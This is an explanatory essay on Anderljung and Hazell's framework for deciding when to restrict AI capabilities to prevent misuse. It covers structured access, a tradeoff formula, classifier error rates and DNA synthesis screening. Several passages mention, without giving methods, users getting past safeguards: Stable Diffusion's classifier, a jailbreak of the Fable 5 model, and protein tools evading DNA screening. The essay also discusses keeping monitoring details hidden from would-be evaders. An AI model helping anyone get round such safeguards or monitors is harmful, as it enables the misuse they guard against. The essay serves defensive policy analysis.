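# Anderljung and Hazell on when to restrict AI capabilities to prevent misuse

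## The paper and the points at which misuse can be stopped

AI misuse is the intentional use of artificial intelligence to achieve harmful outcomes, such as writing malware with a chatbot or making a pornographic image of a real person without that person's consent. A government or an AI company can try to prevent it by limiting what AI systems can do or who may use them. It can instead defend against the harm later, with spam filters, content moderation or criminal law. In March 2023 Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, released *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a paper on how to choose between these approaches. They generally prefer the later defences, but argue that some misuses warrant restrictions on capabilities and that such cases will become more common as AI improves.

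### Where the paper came from

On August 22, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. OpenAI had tightly restricted what users could generate with DALL-E 2, a similar model. Stability AI instead published its model's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run and alter a copy. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists two safeguards: a licence that makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and a classifier, on by default, that removes unwanted images. Users could easily adjust the classifier's settings.

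A month later, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her letter, reproduced on the website Vote Smart, said that people had already used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography, some of it showing real people. She wrote that the classifier did not stop such uses because anyone could get round it by using the open code. She urged the two officials to use any authority they had against such releases, including export controls, which the United States already applied to some technical data with both beneficial and harmful uses. DataGuidance reported that she sent a second letter in October, about AI's risks to biosecurity.

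Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, answered the first letter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that few people want gatekeepers for the internet for that reason. In Khurana's view, the law should instead hold the individual responsible after the fact, unless the maker built the tool for harm. Khurana also argued that a restriction would sacrifice benefits, since developers had built a wave of new products on Stability AI's interface in under two months. But the law can only punish offenders it can identify, and Eshoo had already observed that nobody can know how many illegal images people generate on their own computers.

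OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within days, according to Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot*, criminals on dark web forums were using it to produce buggy but working malware, tutorials on manipulating people, and money-making schemes. *OPWNAI* (2023), by the security company Check Point's research team, describes similar activity. According to Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023), the team found three instances in December of hackers discussing ChatGPT as a way to write malware, encryption tools or code for illicit marketplaces. Recorded Future found nothing as serious as ransomware, although Check Point thought one of the encryption tools could be turned into ransomware with minor fixes.

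Anderljung and Hazell cite both of Eshoo's letters and both security companies' reports. The evidence available to them in early 2023 therefore showed more about how quickly people misuse a new system than about how much damage they can do with it.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) condensed the argument into a post for GovAI's website, *Preventing harms from AI misuse*, in August 2023. Moritz von Knebel joined them as third author of a later journal article in AI & SOCIETY, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025). Its abstract presents the same framework and the same three examples as the preprint: novel toxins, harmful images and spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one recipient).

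None of the three cases in the 2023 paper is biological, and its toxin example concerns chemical agents that a drug-discovery model generated. Bioweapons are more prominent in the August post, where Anderljung and Hazell warn that scientific AI systems could help someone design biological weapons more destructive than known pathogens. In the 2025 abstract, Anderljung and colleagues give the fear that AI could help people acquire bioweapons as one reason for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

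### What counts as misuse

The definition of misuse goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), a survey of security threats from AI. Misuse in this sense must be intentional, so a bank whose scoring model accidentally disadvantages a minority has not misused AI, and neither has a clinic whose chatbot gives a patient bad advice. Brundage and colleagues also set aside indirect threats to security, such as mass unemployment, and the dangers of races between non-malicious competitors.

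Their original wording specifies that the outcomes are harmful "from the victim's point of view", a qualification that Anderljung and Hazell drop. Under the original wording, an army that uses AI to strike a legitimate military target is misusing it, because the people under attack suffer harm. Dropping the qualification means that somebody has to decide whose judgement of harm counts.

Anderljung and Hazell accept that this makes misuse a contentious concept, and their examples show why. When they discuss American export controls on AI chips, they refer to what the US government "considers" Chinese misuse in surveillance and military affairs. The Chinese government presumably disagrees. Democracies also disagree internally. Several US cities have banned their police from using facial recognition, while others allow it. The framework helps with choosing a remedy once a use has been judged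 harmful, but it does not settle disputes about that judgement, so two governments could apply it correctly and restrict opposite things.

Nonconsensual sexual images are a comparatively easy case because hardly anyone defends them, but even here the boundary needs care. Khurana noted that the First Amendment protects many kinds of pornographic and offensive speech. The lack of consent is therefore what makes such an image a misuse, and the image itself doesn't show whether the person consented.

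### The three stages of the Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capability to cause harm, then uses it to cause harm, and finally faces consequences while the victim seeks a remedy. In their August post, they follow non-consensual pornographic deepfakes (realistic synthetic images) through all three stages.

At the capability stage, the offender does not yet have the image. An AI company can build in safeguards to stop its image generator from producing sexual content, and it can keep the model's weights private so that users cannot remove the safeguards. A capability intervention is any measure that changes which capabilities exist, who has them or how people may use them.

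Harm mitigation begins once the image exists. Much of the damage comes from circulation, so a social media platform can prevent a good deal of harm by recognising the image and stopping people from sharing it, without any change to the generator. This does little about copies sent in private messages.

The response stage covers what happens afterwards. A person caught making explicit images of minors can lose access to the AI system and face prosecution, which may also deter others. Penalties often apply even when an attempt fails. Anderljung and Hazell note that prosecutors can charge even an incompetent assassin with attempted murder.

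Consequences can also fall on third parties that made the misuse possible. US law lets credit card holders challenge unauthorised charges above 50 dollars, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. A rule that made platforms pay for deepfakes they failed to remove would work the same way. Officials can also change their own procedures. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on the Medicaid health programme, and the authorities took them seriously until the student confessed. Partly in response, the US government's portal for public comments added CAPTCHAs, tests that distinguish people from programs.

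Mitigation and response measures are both downstream defences, meaning they take the offender's capability as given. Anderljung and Hazell prefer them where they suffice, because measures closer to the harm tend to interfere less with legitimate use. The stages can overlap. Anderljung and Hazell count removing a person's access as a response, but it also restricts that person's capability from then on.

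### Ways to restrict a capability

Most of the paper's controversial content concerns the capability stage, which covers a wide range of measures. The developer can change the model itself by leaving sexual images out of the training data, which makes it harder for the model to learn to draw them, or by training it further to refuse requests for them. Neither step can separate pictures of consenting adults from pictures that humiliate a colleague, so both remove legitimate uses along with the abuse.

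A developer can instead leave the model as it is and restrict how people use it, by setting rules on permitted purposes and filtering incoming requests or outgoing images. It can also restrict who uses it. For example, Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford writes that a company that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet applicants and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. Vetting lets everyone else keep access to the model's medical knowledge, but it depends on applicants telling the truth. Early experience with ChatGPT's phone verification was mixed. Recorded Future found users of criminal forums asking how to get an account without a verified phone number, which suggests the check was a nuisance to them, but it also found tutorials on registering with temporary numbers.

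Restrictions of this kind hold only while the developer keeps control of the model, which is the central idea of Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Anderljung and Hazell take the term "structured access" from that paper. It means that people use a model through a controlled interface and never receive the weights. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Two sorts of control have to work together. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, while controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from removing the use controls or building a version without them. If the developer publishes the weights, even an excellent filter no longer prevents misuse, because users can retrain the model to do what the developer had blocked.

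Structured access can in principle apply to software on the user's own machine, but Shevlane considers cloud services much better suited to it. Suppose the image generator runs on the company's servers. The user sends a description, the company's software checks it, the model draws the picture, and the company can inspect the result before returning it. If users find a phrase that gets past the filter, the company can block it the next day. It can also withdraw a feature that proves harmful. The company can't do any of this with a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

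Shevlane argues that developers can't prevent misuse by publishing a model with the dangerous part held back, because people will know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either get no text or find a substitute online and have the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies.

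An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. Shevlane replies that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them, and that a company can let academics test a private model without giving them a copy. None of these safeguards is guaranteed, and Anderljung and Hazell warn that if companies deny academics access to the most advanced models for fear of misuse, society becomes less able to scrutinise those models.

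Further upstream, governments and companies can limit what goes into making a model, by controlling the supply of specialised chips or asking researchers not to publish code and methods. Some restrictions do not concern AI at all. A list of toxic molecules does harm only if someone synthesises one, so Anderljung and Hazell want companies that offer chemical synthesis to screen their orders. The same reasoning applies to laboratories that print DNA on request, and Shevlane mentions proposals to build locks into the printing machines. Sexual deepfakes have no such bottleneck, because the offender needs only a computer and some photographs of the victim. This is one reason why measures have to differ from one misuse to the next.

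From this range Anderljung and Hazell single out three proposals in the August post:

- Developers should sometimes refrain from open-sourcing high-risk systems and offer structured access instead. Once a system is open, it is harder to keep users from removing its safeguards or adding dangerous capabilities, and nobody can undo the release, even if severe harm starts to emerge. In sufficiently serious cases governments may wish to make structured access compulsory.
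- Some systems nobody should build or share at all, the clearest case being a system whose purpose is to cause harm. An application that undresses people in photographs would qualify. Anderljung and Hazell extend this, more tentatively, to certain dual-use systems if dangerous capabilities keep emerging that their developers did not plan.
- Companies and governments can limit access to the inputs for powerful AI, as the United States did with its chip export controls. Cloud computing providers could check who their customers are, much as banks do, so that nobody rents their hardware to develop or deploy a harmful system.

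Eshoo would have liked much of this list. Khurana's exception for tools made to cause harm also covers the core of the second proposal, so the real dispute is over general-purpose models with public weights.

### Measures that amend a misuse

Anderljung and Hazell describe some capability interventions that "amend" a misuse instead of blocking it. The offender can still carry it out, but in a form that is easier to detect and punish later in the chain. For example, the owner of an image generator can insert an invisible watermark into every picture, which helps a social media platform recognise that the picture came from a model. The owner can also log each output with the account that requested it. If a fake nude photograph of a student then turns up at her school, the platform has a better chance of catching it and the police can start with the account that requested it.

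These measures are appealing because they barely affect anyone else. A person who generates pictures of castles loses nothing when the pictures carry an invisible watermark. Logging is more intrusive because it records what every user asked for, and Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that measures against misuse can raise privacy concerns.

To act on a deepfake, a platform may have to establish that the picture is explicit, that it shows a real person and that a model made it. A watermark establishes only the last of these. Amending also works best when the company still runs the model. Someone with a downloaded copy keeps no log that the police could use, and can delete a watermarking step from the code as easily as Stable Diffusion's users got round its classifier. Building the mark into the model's weights partly solves this. Researchers have demonstrated a technique that gives each copy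 of an image model its own fingerprint, which appears in every picture the copy produces and identifies who received that copy. This helps when a developer gives copies to known recipients, but is of little use when anyone can download the same file anonymously.

Companies can also stop misuse by monitoring a user's behaviour over time. An account that keeps producing suspicious material gives the company stronger grounds to investigate or reduce its access than a single odd request would. Anderljung and Hazell advise companies not to publicise the details of these checks, because users who know what is monitored could avoid detection.

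## How to weigh a proposed restriction

Almost any measure against misuse also hinders some beneficial use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their August post gives the example of a language model that is not allowed to produce any text related to violence. The rule prevents some harmful content, but it also stops people from using the model to write or analyse a crime novel. Measures against misuse can also cost money.

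Preventing misuse can also make legitimate use more valuable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. Email would then be much less useful. A decision-maker therefore has to estimate how much a restriction would help legitimate users as well as how much it would hinder them.

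### Why later measures usually interfere less

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. The person may be a criminal, or a security professional hired by the network's owner to look for weaknesses. The developer sees only the question, whereas someone investigating an actual break-in can find out whether the owner agreed to it.

This difference in information is the main reason Anderljung and Hazell prefer downstream defences where they suffice. Later measures can respond to what a person produced with a model and how they used it, so they tend to affect fewer innocent people. Law enforcement also mostly punishes crimes after the fact, but some measures apply earlier. Drone manufacturers program their products to hover at the edge of forbidden zones, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts ingredients as well as finished weapons.

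The drawback is that the better information comes after the offender has acted. This delay matters a great deal for a weapon, but little for a fraudulent email that a filter can still intercept.

### Three conditions for restricting a capability

According to Anderljung and Hazell, three conditions favour a restriction: defences at the other stages are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and there is a targeted way to intervene. The abstracts of the 2023 paper and the 2025 article join these conditions with "and", but in the August post only "some or all" of them need to hold. The "some or all" version fits their examples better, since an application built to do harm can deserve a ban even if courts could also punish its users.

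Anderljung and Hazell use nuclear weapons as an example of a threat against which other defences are insufficient. A nuclear attack is hard to defend against, and missile defence systems may make a confrontation more likely. States can threaten retaliation, but that risks escalation, so they try to stop others from acquiring the weapons. Anderljung and Hazell explain American controls on chip exports to China in the same way, since US officials can probably do little about Chinese uses of AI once the chips have arrived.

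A capability's harm can be large relative to its benefits or large in absolute terms. DeepNude, an application that removes the clothes from people in photographs, does far more harm than good, so a restriction that makes it worthless is "a blessing, not a curse". The same is true of a model designed to strip watermarks from AI-generated images. Drug-discovery software is different because its benefits may well exceed its harms. The severity of a possible chemical attack is a reason to spend heavily on a precise safeguard, but not to ban the software.

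Anderljung and Hazell's main example of a targeted means is monitoring outputs over time. Some invented numbers illustrate why this can work so well. Suppose a filter recognises half of all harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the company acts only on accounts with at least three flags in 20 requests, it will catch practically every persistent misuser, but only about one innocent user in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which they won't be for a professional penetration tester, whose harmless requests routinely look suspicious.

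### The formula and its break-even point

The conditions do not say how much benefit is worth giving up. For that, Anderljung and Hazell propose multiplying two ratios:

(misuses / uses × harm per misuse / value per use) × (true positive rate / false positive rate × effect on misuses / effect on uses)

The first bracket is the Value Ratio, the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The second is the Targetedness Ratio, which measures how strongly an intervention affects misuse compared with legitimate use. The true positive rate is the share of misuses that the intervention flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that it wrongly flags. The "effects" are the shares of harm or value that the intervention removes in the cases it flags. A flat refusal removes all of the harm or value in those cases, while a warning may remove very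 little.

The break-even point follows from comparing the harm prevented with the value lost. Let there be M misuses that each do harm h, and U uses that are each worth v. A filter catches a share t of the misuses and removes a share a of their harm. It wrongly flags a share f of the uses and removes a share b of their value. Then:

harm prevented = M × h × t × a

value lost = U × v × f × b

The formula, (M/U × h/v) × (t/f × a/b), is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. The two are equal at a score of 1, and above 1 the filter does more good than harm.

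A total ban stops all misuse and all legitimate use, so it removes all of the system's harm and value. All four terms of the Targetedness Ratio are then 1, and the ban's score equals the Value Ratio. The ban passes only if the system does more harm than good overall, as DeepNude does. A filter that blocked requests at random would get the same score.

One sentence in the 2023 paper inverts the formula, defining the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage decrease in use value divided by the percentage decrease in harm. Under that definition, a better filter would score lower. Anderljung and Hazell elsewhere treat a high ratio as desirable, so they clearly meant the formula. The abstract of the 2025 article contains no formula, so it does not show whether Anderljung and colleagues corrected the definition.

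The score, harm prevented divided by value lost, shows whether a measure is better than doing nothing, but it is a poor way to rank measures. If a system's misuses do 200 units of harm and its other uses do 100 units of good, a ban scores 2 and produces a net gain of 100. A filter that catches 10% of misuses and blocks 0.1% of other uses scores 200, but its net gain is just under 20. To choose between measures, a decision-maker should subtract the value lost from the harm prevented.

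### What real error rates imply

The only measured error rates in the 2023 paper are for an OpenAI classifier that detects AI-written text. It caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Anderljung and Hazell say this may not be targeted enough.

Suppose a misuse filter has such rates, there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and the filter blocks whatever it flags, so that the two effects are equal. Its true positive rate is 2.9 times its false positive rate, so it blocks about 3,460 legitimate uses for every misuse it stops. For the filter to break even, a misuse has to do about 3,460 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. If an average legitimate use is worth 20 cents, that is about 690 dollars of harm. A filter that caught 90% of misuses and flagged 0.1% of legitimate uses would lower the multiple to about 11 and the harm required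 to a little over two dollars.

The assumed frequency of misuse matters just as much. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety monitors, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic. At that rate, even OpenAI's 2023 classifier would do as much good as harm if each misuse did only four times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. But the 8% covers all malicious queries, and attempts to build weapons must be far rarer.

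Newer safeguards have much better error rates. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a monitor that detects 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. They chose difficult benign sessions, so ordinary users would presumably trigger the monitor less often. The ratio of the two rates is approximate, because the first is measured per passage and the second per session.

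*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on the live traffic of the AI company Anthropic. The filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These figures include any real misuse, so the share of legitimate uses flagged is almost certainly no higher. The paper reports how often people who tried to get past the filter succeeded but gives no single catch rate, so the table assumes 90% for both versions. It also assumes one misuse per 10,000 uses and equal effects throughout.

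| Safeguard | Misuses caught | Uses flagged | Ratio | Uses blocked per misuse stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text classifier, 2023 | 26% | 9% | 2.9 | 3,460 |
| Alfano and colleagues | 93.1% | 5% | 19 | 540 |
| Predecessor of Constitutional Classifiers++ | 90% (assumed) | 0.38% | 237 | 42 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 90% (assumed) | 0.05% | 1,800 | 6 |

A small test can make a classifier look more precise than it is. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In preliminary testing, it detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts with no false positives, which makes the ratio of true to false positives infinite. But the test used only a little over 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that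 only about 80 of them were harmless. With a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could be almost 4%. When the classifier was later used on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East.

Developers can also improve the Targetedness Ratio by restricting flagged requests less severely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a model that launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocked users got an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model. This probably reduces misuse more than legitimate use, since someone asking about a blood test loses little from the switch, while someone designing a pathogen loses the more advanced help.

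In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. If nearly all of those fallbacks had been false positives and the filter still catches as much misuse as before, the Targetedness Ratio rose more than sixfold. Professional biologists gained less because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

### What the formula leaves out

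The formula has no term for fixed costs. A filter that prevents 2 million dollars of harm and destroys 1 million dollars of value scores 2, but it isn't worth building if that costs 3 million dollars. Fixed costs can be substantial. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Running costs also matter. The predecessor of the filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested increased computing costs by 23%. The condition that harm be large partly makes up for the missing term, because Anderljung and Hazell say that very large harms justify higher fixed costs.

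The formula also leaves out existing defences. If banks already stop 95% of a kind of fraud, keeping a model from assisting with it prevents only a twentieth of the harm the fraud would do without those defences. Anyone using the formula should therefore enter only the harm that remains after other defences, which can lower the score by a factor of 20 in a case like this. The condition that other stages be insufficient fully covers this problem.

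None of the three conditions covers misusers who switch to another model. If nine out of ten blocked misusers get the same help elsewhere, the harm prevented falls to a tenth. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to demonstrate how to exploit a software vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, including its own older Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Using that 99% catch rate in the formula would overstate the harm prevented, because an attacker who wanted the demonstration could have used one of the other eight models.

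In discussing toxins, Anderljung and Hazell admit that some people could train their own model, but argue that reducing the number of people able to cause harm still helps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) expresses this argument mathematically for models that anyone can download and whose safeguards skilled users can remove. Other things being equal, the safeguards are worth having if the opportunistic misuse they deter outweighs the friction they add to defensive work. So a restriction that experts can evade may still be worthwhile if amateurs do much of the damage.

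Averages cause the most trouble because a sample can miss rare, very large harms. Suppose that, of a million misuses, one costs 10 billion dollars and the rest cost 100 dollars each. The average is about 10,100 dollars, but a researcher who sampled a few thousand incidents would almost certainly miss the largest one and report an average of 100. To apply the condition about large harm, decision-makers have to look for such cases, but the condition includes no way to estimate how likely they are.

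Multiplying averages also assumes that a filter catches the worst misuses as often as the trivial ones. Skilled attackers probably do more damage and evade filters more often, so the formula probably overstates the harm prevented.

The formula can also understate the value lost, because a filter may block valuable requests more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but on 26.05% of those in a much harder test. If 99 simple questions were worth one unit each, one expert question were worth 100, and the filter blocked them at these rates, the formula's use of averages would put the loss at about an eighth of its true size. The paper also reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink.

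### The estimates that Anderljung and Hazell asked for

Anderljung and Hazell end by asking other researchers to identify high-risk misuses and how much harm they could do, estimate the Misuse-Use Tradeoff empirically for interventions such as filters on image and language models, and develop better techniques for defending against misuse. Filling in the formula depends mostly on the tradeoff estimates. Some early safeguards may well have failed the test. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a later GovAI post, Clifford suggested that some might not be worth their downsides for users, but gave no figures.

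Later work has made progress on estimating harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and testers record how long it takes to get each one past the safeguards. The developer combines those times with estimates of how long a novice would persist and how likely the novice would be to succeed. This gives the expected harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. The procedure accounts for attackers who keep trying better than a fixed catch rate does, but it doesn't count the benefits lost when safeguards refuse legitimate requests.

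*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates harm in dollars by multiplying the number of additional AI-enabled cyberattacks by their success rate and the harm per attack. For a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the total is about $55.9 billion. An error in any input causes a proportional error in the total, and some of the inputs are uncertain. One of the success rates is 6 in 10, though an earlier evaluation found 3 in 10, and the assumed baseline for harm ranges from $100 billion to $1,000 billion. Estimates this imprecise can show that a risk is large, but they can't settle whether to restrict a capability when the case is close.

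Developers now measure both kinds of error for their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often the model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, and the new model does better than its predecessors on both. That is an improvement however the harms and benefits are weighted. But when a safeguard improves one rate and worsens the other, someone has to judge how much harm a misuse does and how much good a legitimate use does, and the system card's rates don't measure either.

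There still seems to be no estimate that compares, in the same unit, the harm prevented and the value lost through a safeguard in actual use. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) comes closest to meeting the request about techniques. It reviews the evidence for five types of safeguard and their limitations. AI companies hold much of the data an estimate would need, such as how often their filters flag requests and what those users do next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

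## The test applied to toxins, harmful images and phishing

Anderljung and Hazell assess particular misuses by arguing from the three conditions, without putting numbers into their formula. They conclude that some restriction on capabilities is worthwhile for toxins, harmful images and phishing, but that it should be much lighter for phishing than for toxins.

### Toxins

In 2021 two researchers redirected MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed over 40,000 candidates, some of which it predicted would be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents.

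Anderljung and Hazell think models like this warrant restrictions because later defences are weak. A chemical attack could happen almost anywhere, so the harm is hard to limit once someone has the weapon. Ideally, the police would step in while the attacker is still planning. If people could use drug-discovery models only through the owner's servers, the owner could block molecules above a set level of toxicity and make exceptions for approved researchers, such as those developing countermeasures. The owner could also log who generated what, which might help the police prevent an attack or find the attacker afterwards.

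A toxicity filter should interfere with ordinary work less than most filters do, since drug developers usually discard very toxic molecules anyway. It would still hinder some developers, because many chemotherapy drugs are toxic by design.

The bigger weakness is that the researchers built MegaSyn from publicly available data and software, so a capable attacker could build something similar without the filter. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect controls on synthesis and materials to matter even more than controls on the model. An attacker needs the chemical whichever model suggested it, so a synthesis company that screens its orders may catch people who trained their own model as well as people who misused someone else's. Anderljung and Hazell add that governments may have to update the Chemical Weapons Convention and similar efforts as novel toxins become more numerous and more severe.

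### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

In their 2025 article, Anderljung and colleagues extend this reasoning to biological weapons, using DNA synthesis screening as their example. Before shipping made-to-order DNA, the supplier checks what sequence was ordered and who ordered it.

The case for intervening at synthetic DNA is unusually good. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports a comparison of more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, in which none looked as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. Unlike an order for pipettes, a DNA order can also show what the customer is working on, since the sequence might be part of smallpox or the gene for a fluorescent protein. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which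 funds projects in this field, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

Screening was voluntary for most of its history, and it had large gaps. The IFP authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to a coworking office without being asked any questions. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it let suppliers vouch for their own screening. According to IFP, later tests showed that some of those suppliers didn't screen well enough.

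The White House replaced those rules on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes the main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.
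- Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
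- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy sets a 50-nucleotide threshold and takes full effect in October 2027. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026), the 2024 rules started at 200 nucleotides and would have dropped to 50 in October 2026 anyway. The main advance is that NIST will test the screening systems and the suppliers.

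The policy leaves a gap because it binds only people who take federal money. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens is done without federal funding, and a lone attacker is unlikely to seek it. The policy can therefore stop such a person only if suppliers screen all customers, which NTI notes they may do but don't have to.

Biosecurity experts see other gaps in the rules, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could split an order into short pieces and place them with several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the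 money.

In the framework's formula, doubling the catch rate doubles the harm prevented. Gaps in screening matter more here than that implies, because an attacker whom one supplier turns away can try another. A model that IFP describes accounts for these repeated attempts and for the chance that the attacker gives up or is reported by a supplier. In that model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50% to 60%. IFP's target is 80%.

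Their result also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so they advise against publishing lists of those that do. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains, however, that under the new policy the health department will maintain a public register of approved suppliers. Researchers would find it hard to follow the rules without the register, but attackers could also use it to see which suppliers to avoid. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove this problem.

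Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could become such a law, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them. Other countries are not much further along. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the EU expects to adopt a mandate in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply with a US law to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

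The costs of screening look modest. IFP cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. This implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit is avoided pandemic damage, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed probability of an engineered pandemic. Checking customers is the expensive part, but AI is making it cheaper. In one study, AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18.

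Support for mandatory DNA screening is broad. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published Khurana's attack on restricting image models in 2022, helped organise an open letter supporting a mandate in June 2026. According to its notice, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Opposing limits on a general-purpose model is consistent with supporting checks on a dangerous material. The position is also convenient for the AI companies, since DNA suppliers would do the screening.

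### Access to biology models

Restrictions on AI models are still useful alongside DNA screening, partly because AI can weaken the screening. IFP describes a study in *Science* in which protein-design tools from around 2023 could rewrite dangerous sequences so that screening software missed them. Developers have since patched the software, and harmless proteins that researchers rewrote in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function. IFP's authors therefore think suppliers that don't screen at all are a more urgent problem, but they expect better models to reduce this margin of safety.

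It is less clear how much a general-purpose model helps an amateur. The largest randomised trial so far gave 153 biology novices eight weeks of laboratory work, some with access to language models from mid-2025 and some without. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, though the group with access did better on 16 of the 17 tasks. If models still gave novices so little help with the full set, restricting a model would prevent less harm than its answers to exam questions suggest. But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and IFP's authors bet that later trials will find a larger effect.

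AI companies are already restricting access without waiting for those trials. Besides the biology filter on Fable 5, Anthropic keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model, as Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Giving such capabilities to vetted scientists but not the public is known as trusted access, and it closely resembles the approval process that Anderljung and Hazell proposed for toxicity researchers.

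Vetting also adds a risk, because a dishonest scientist or a thief with a scientist's password gets the capabilities that the public version lacks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that companies have evaluated the biological risks of trusted access less consistently than those of the public version. It recommends that companies evaluate trusted access specifically.

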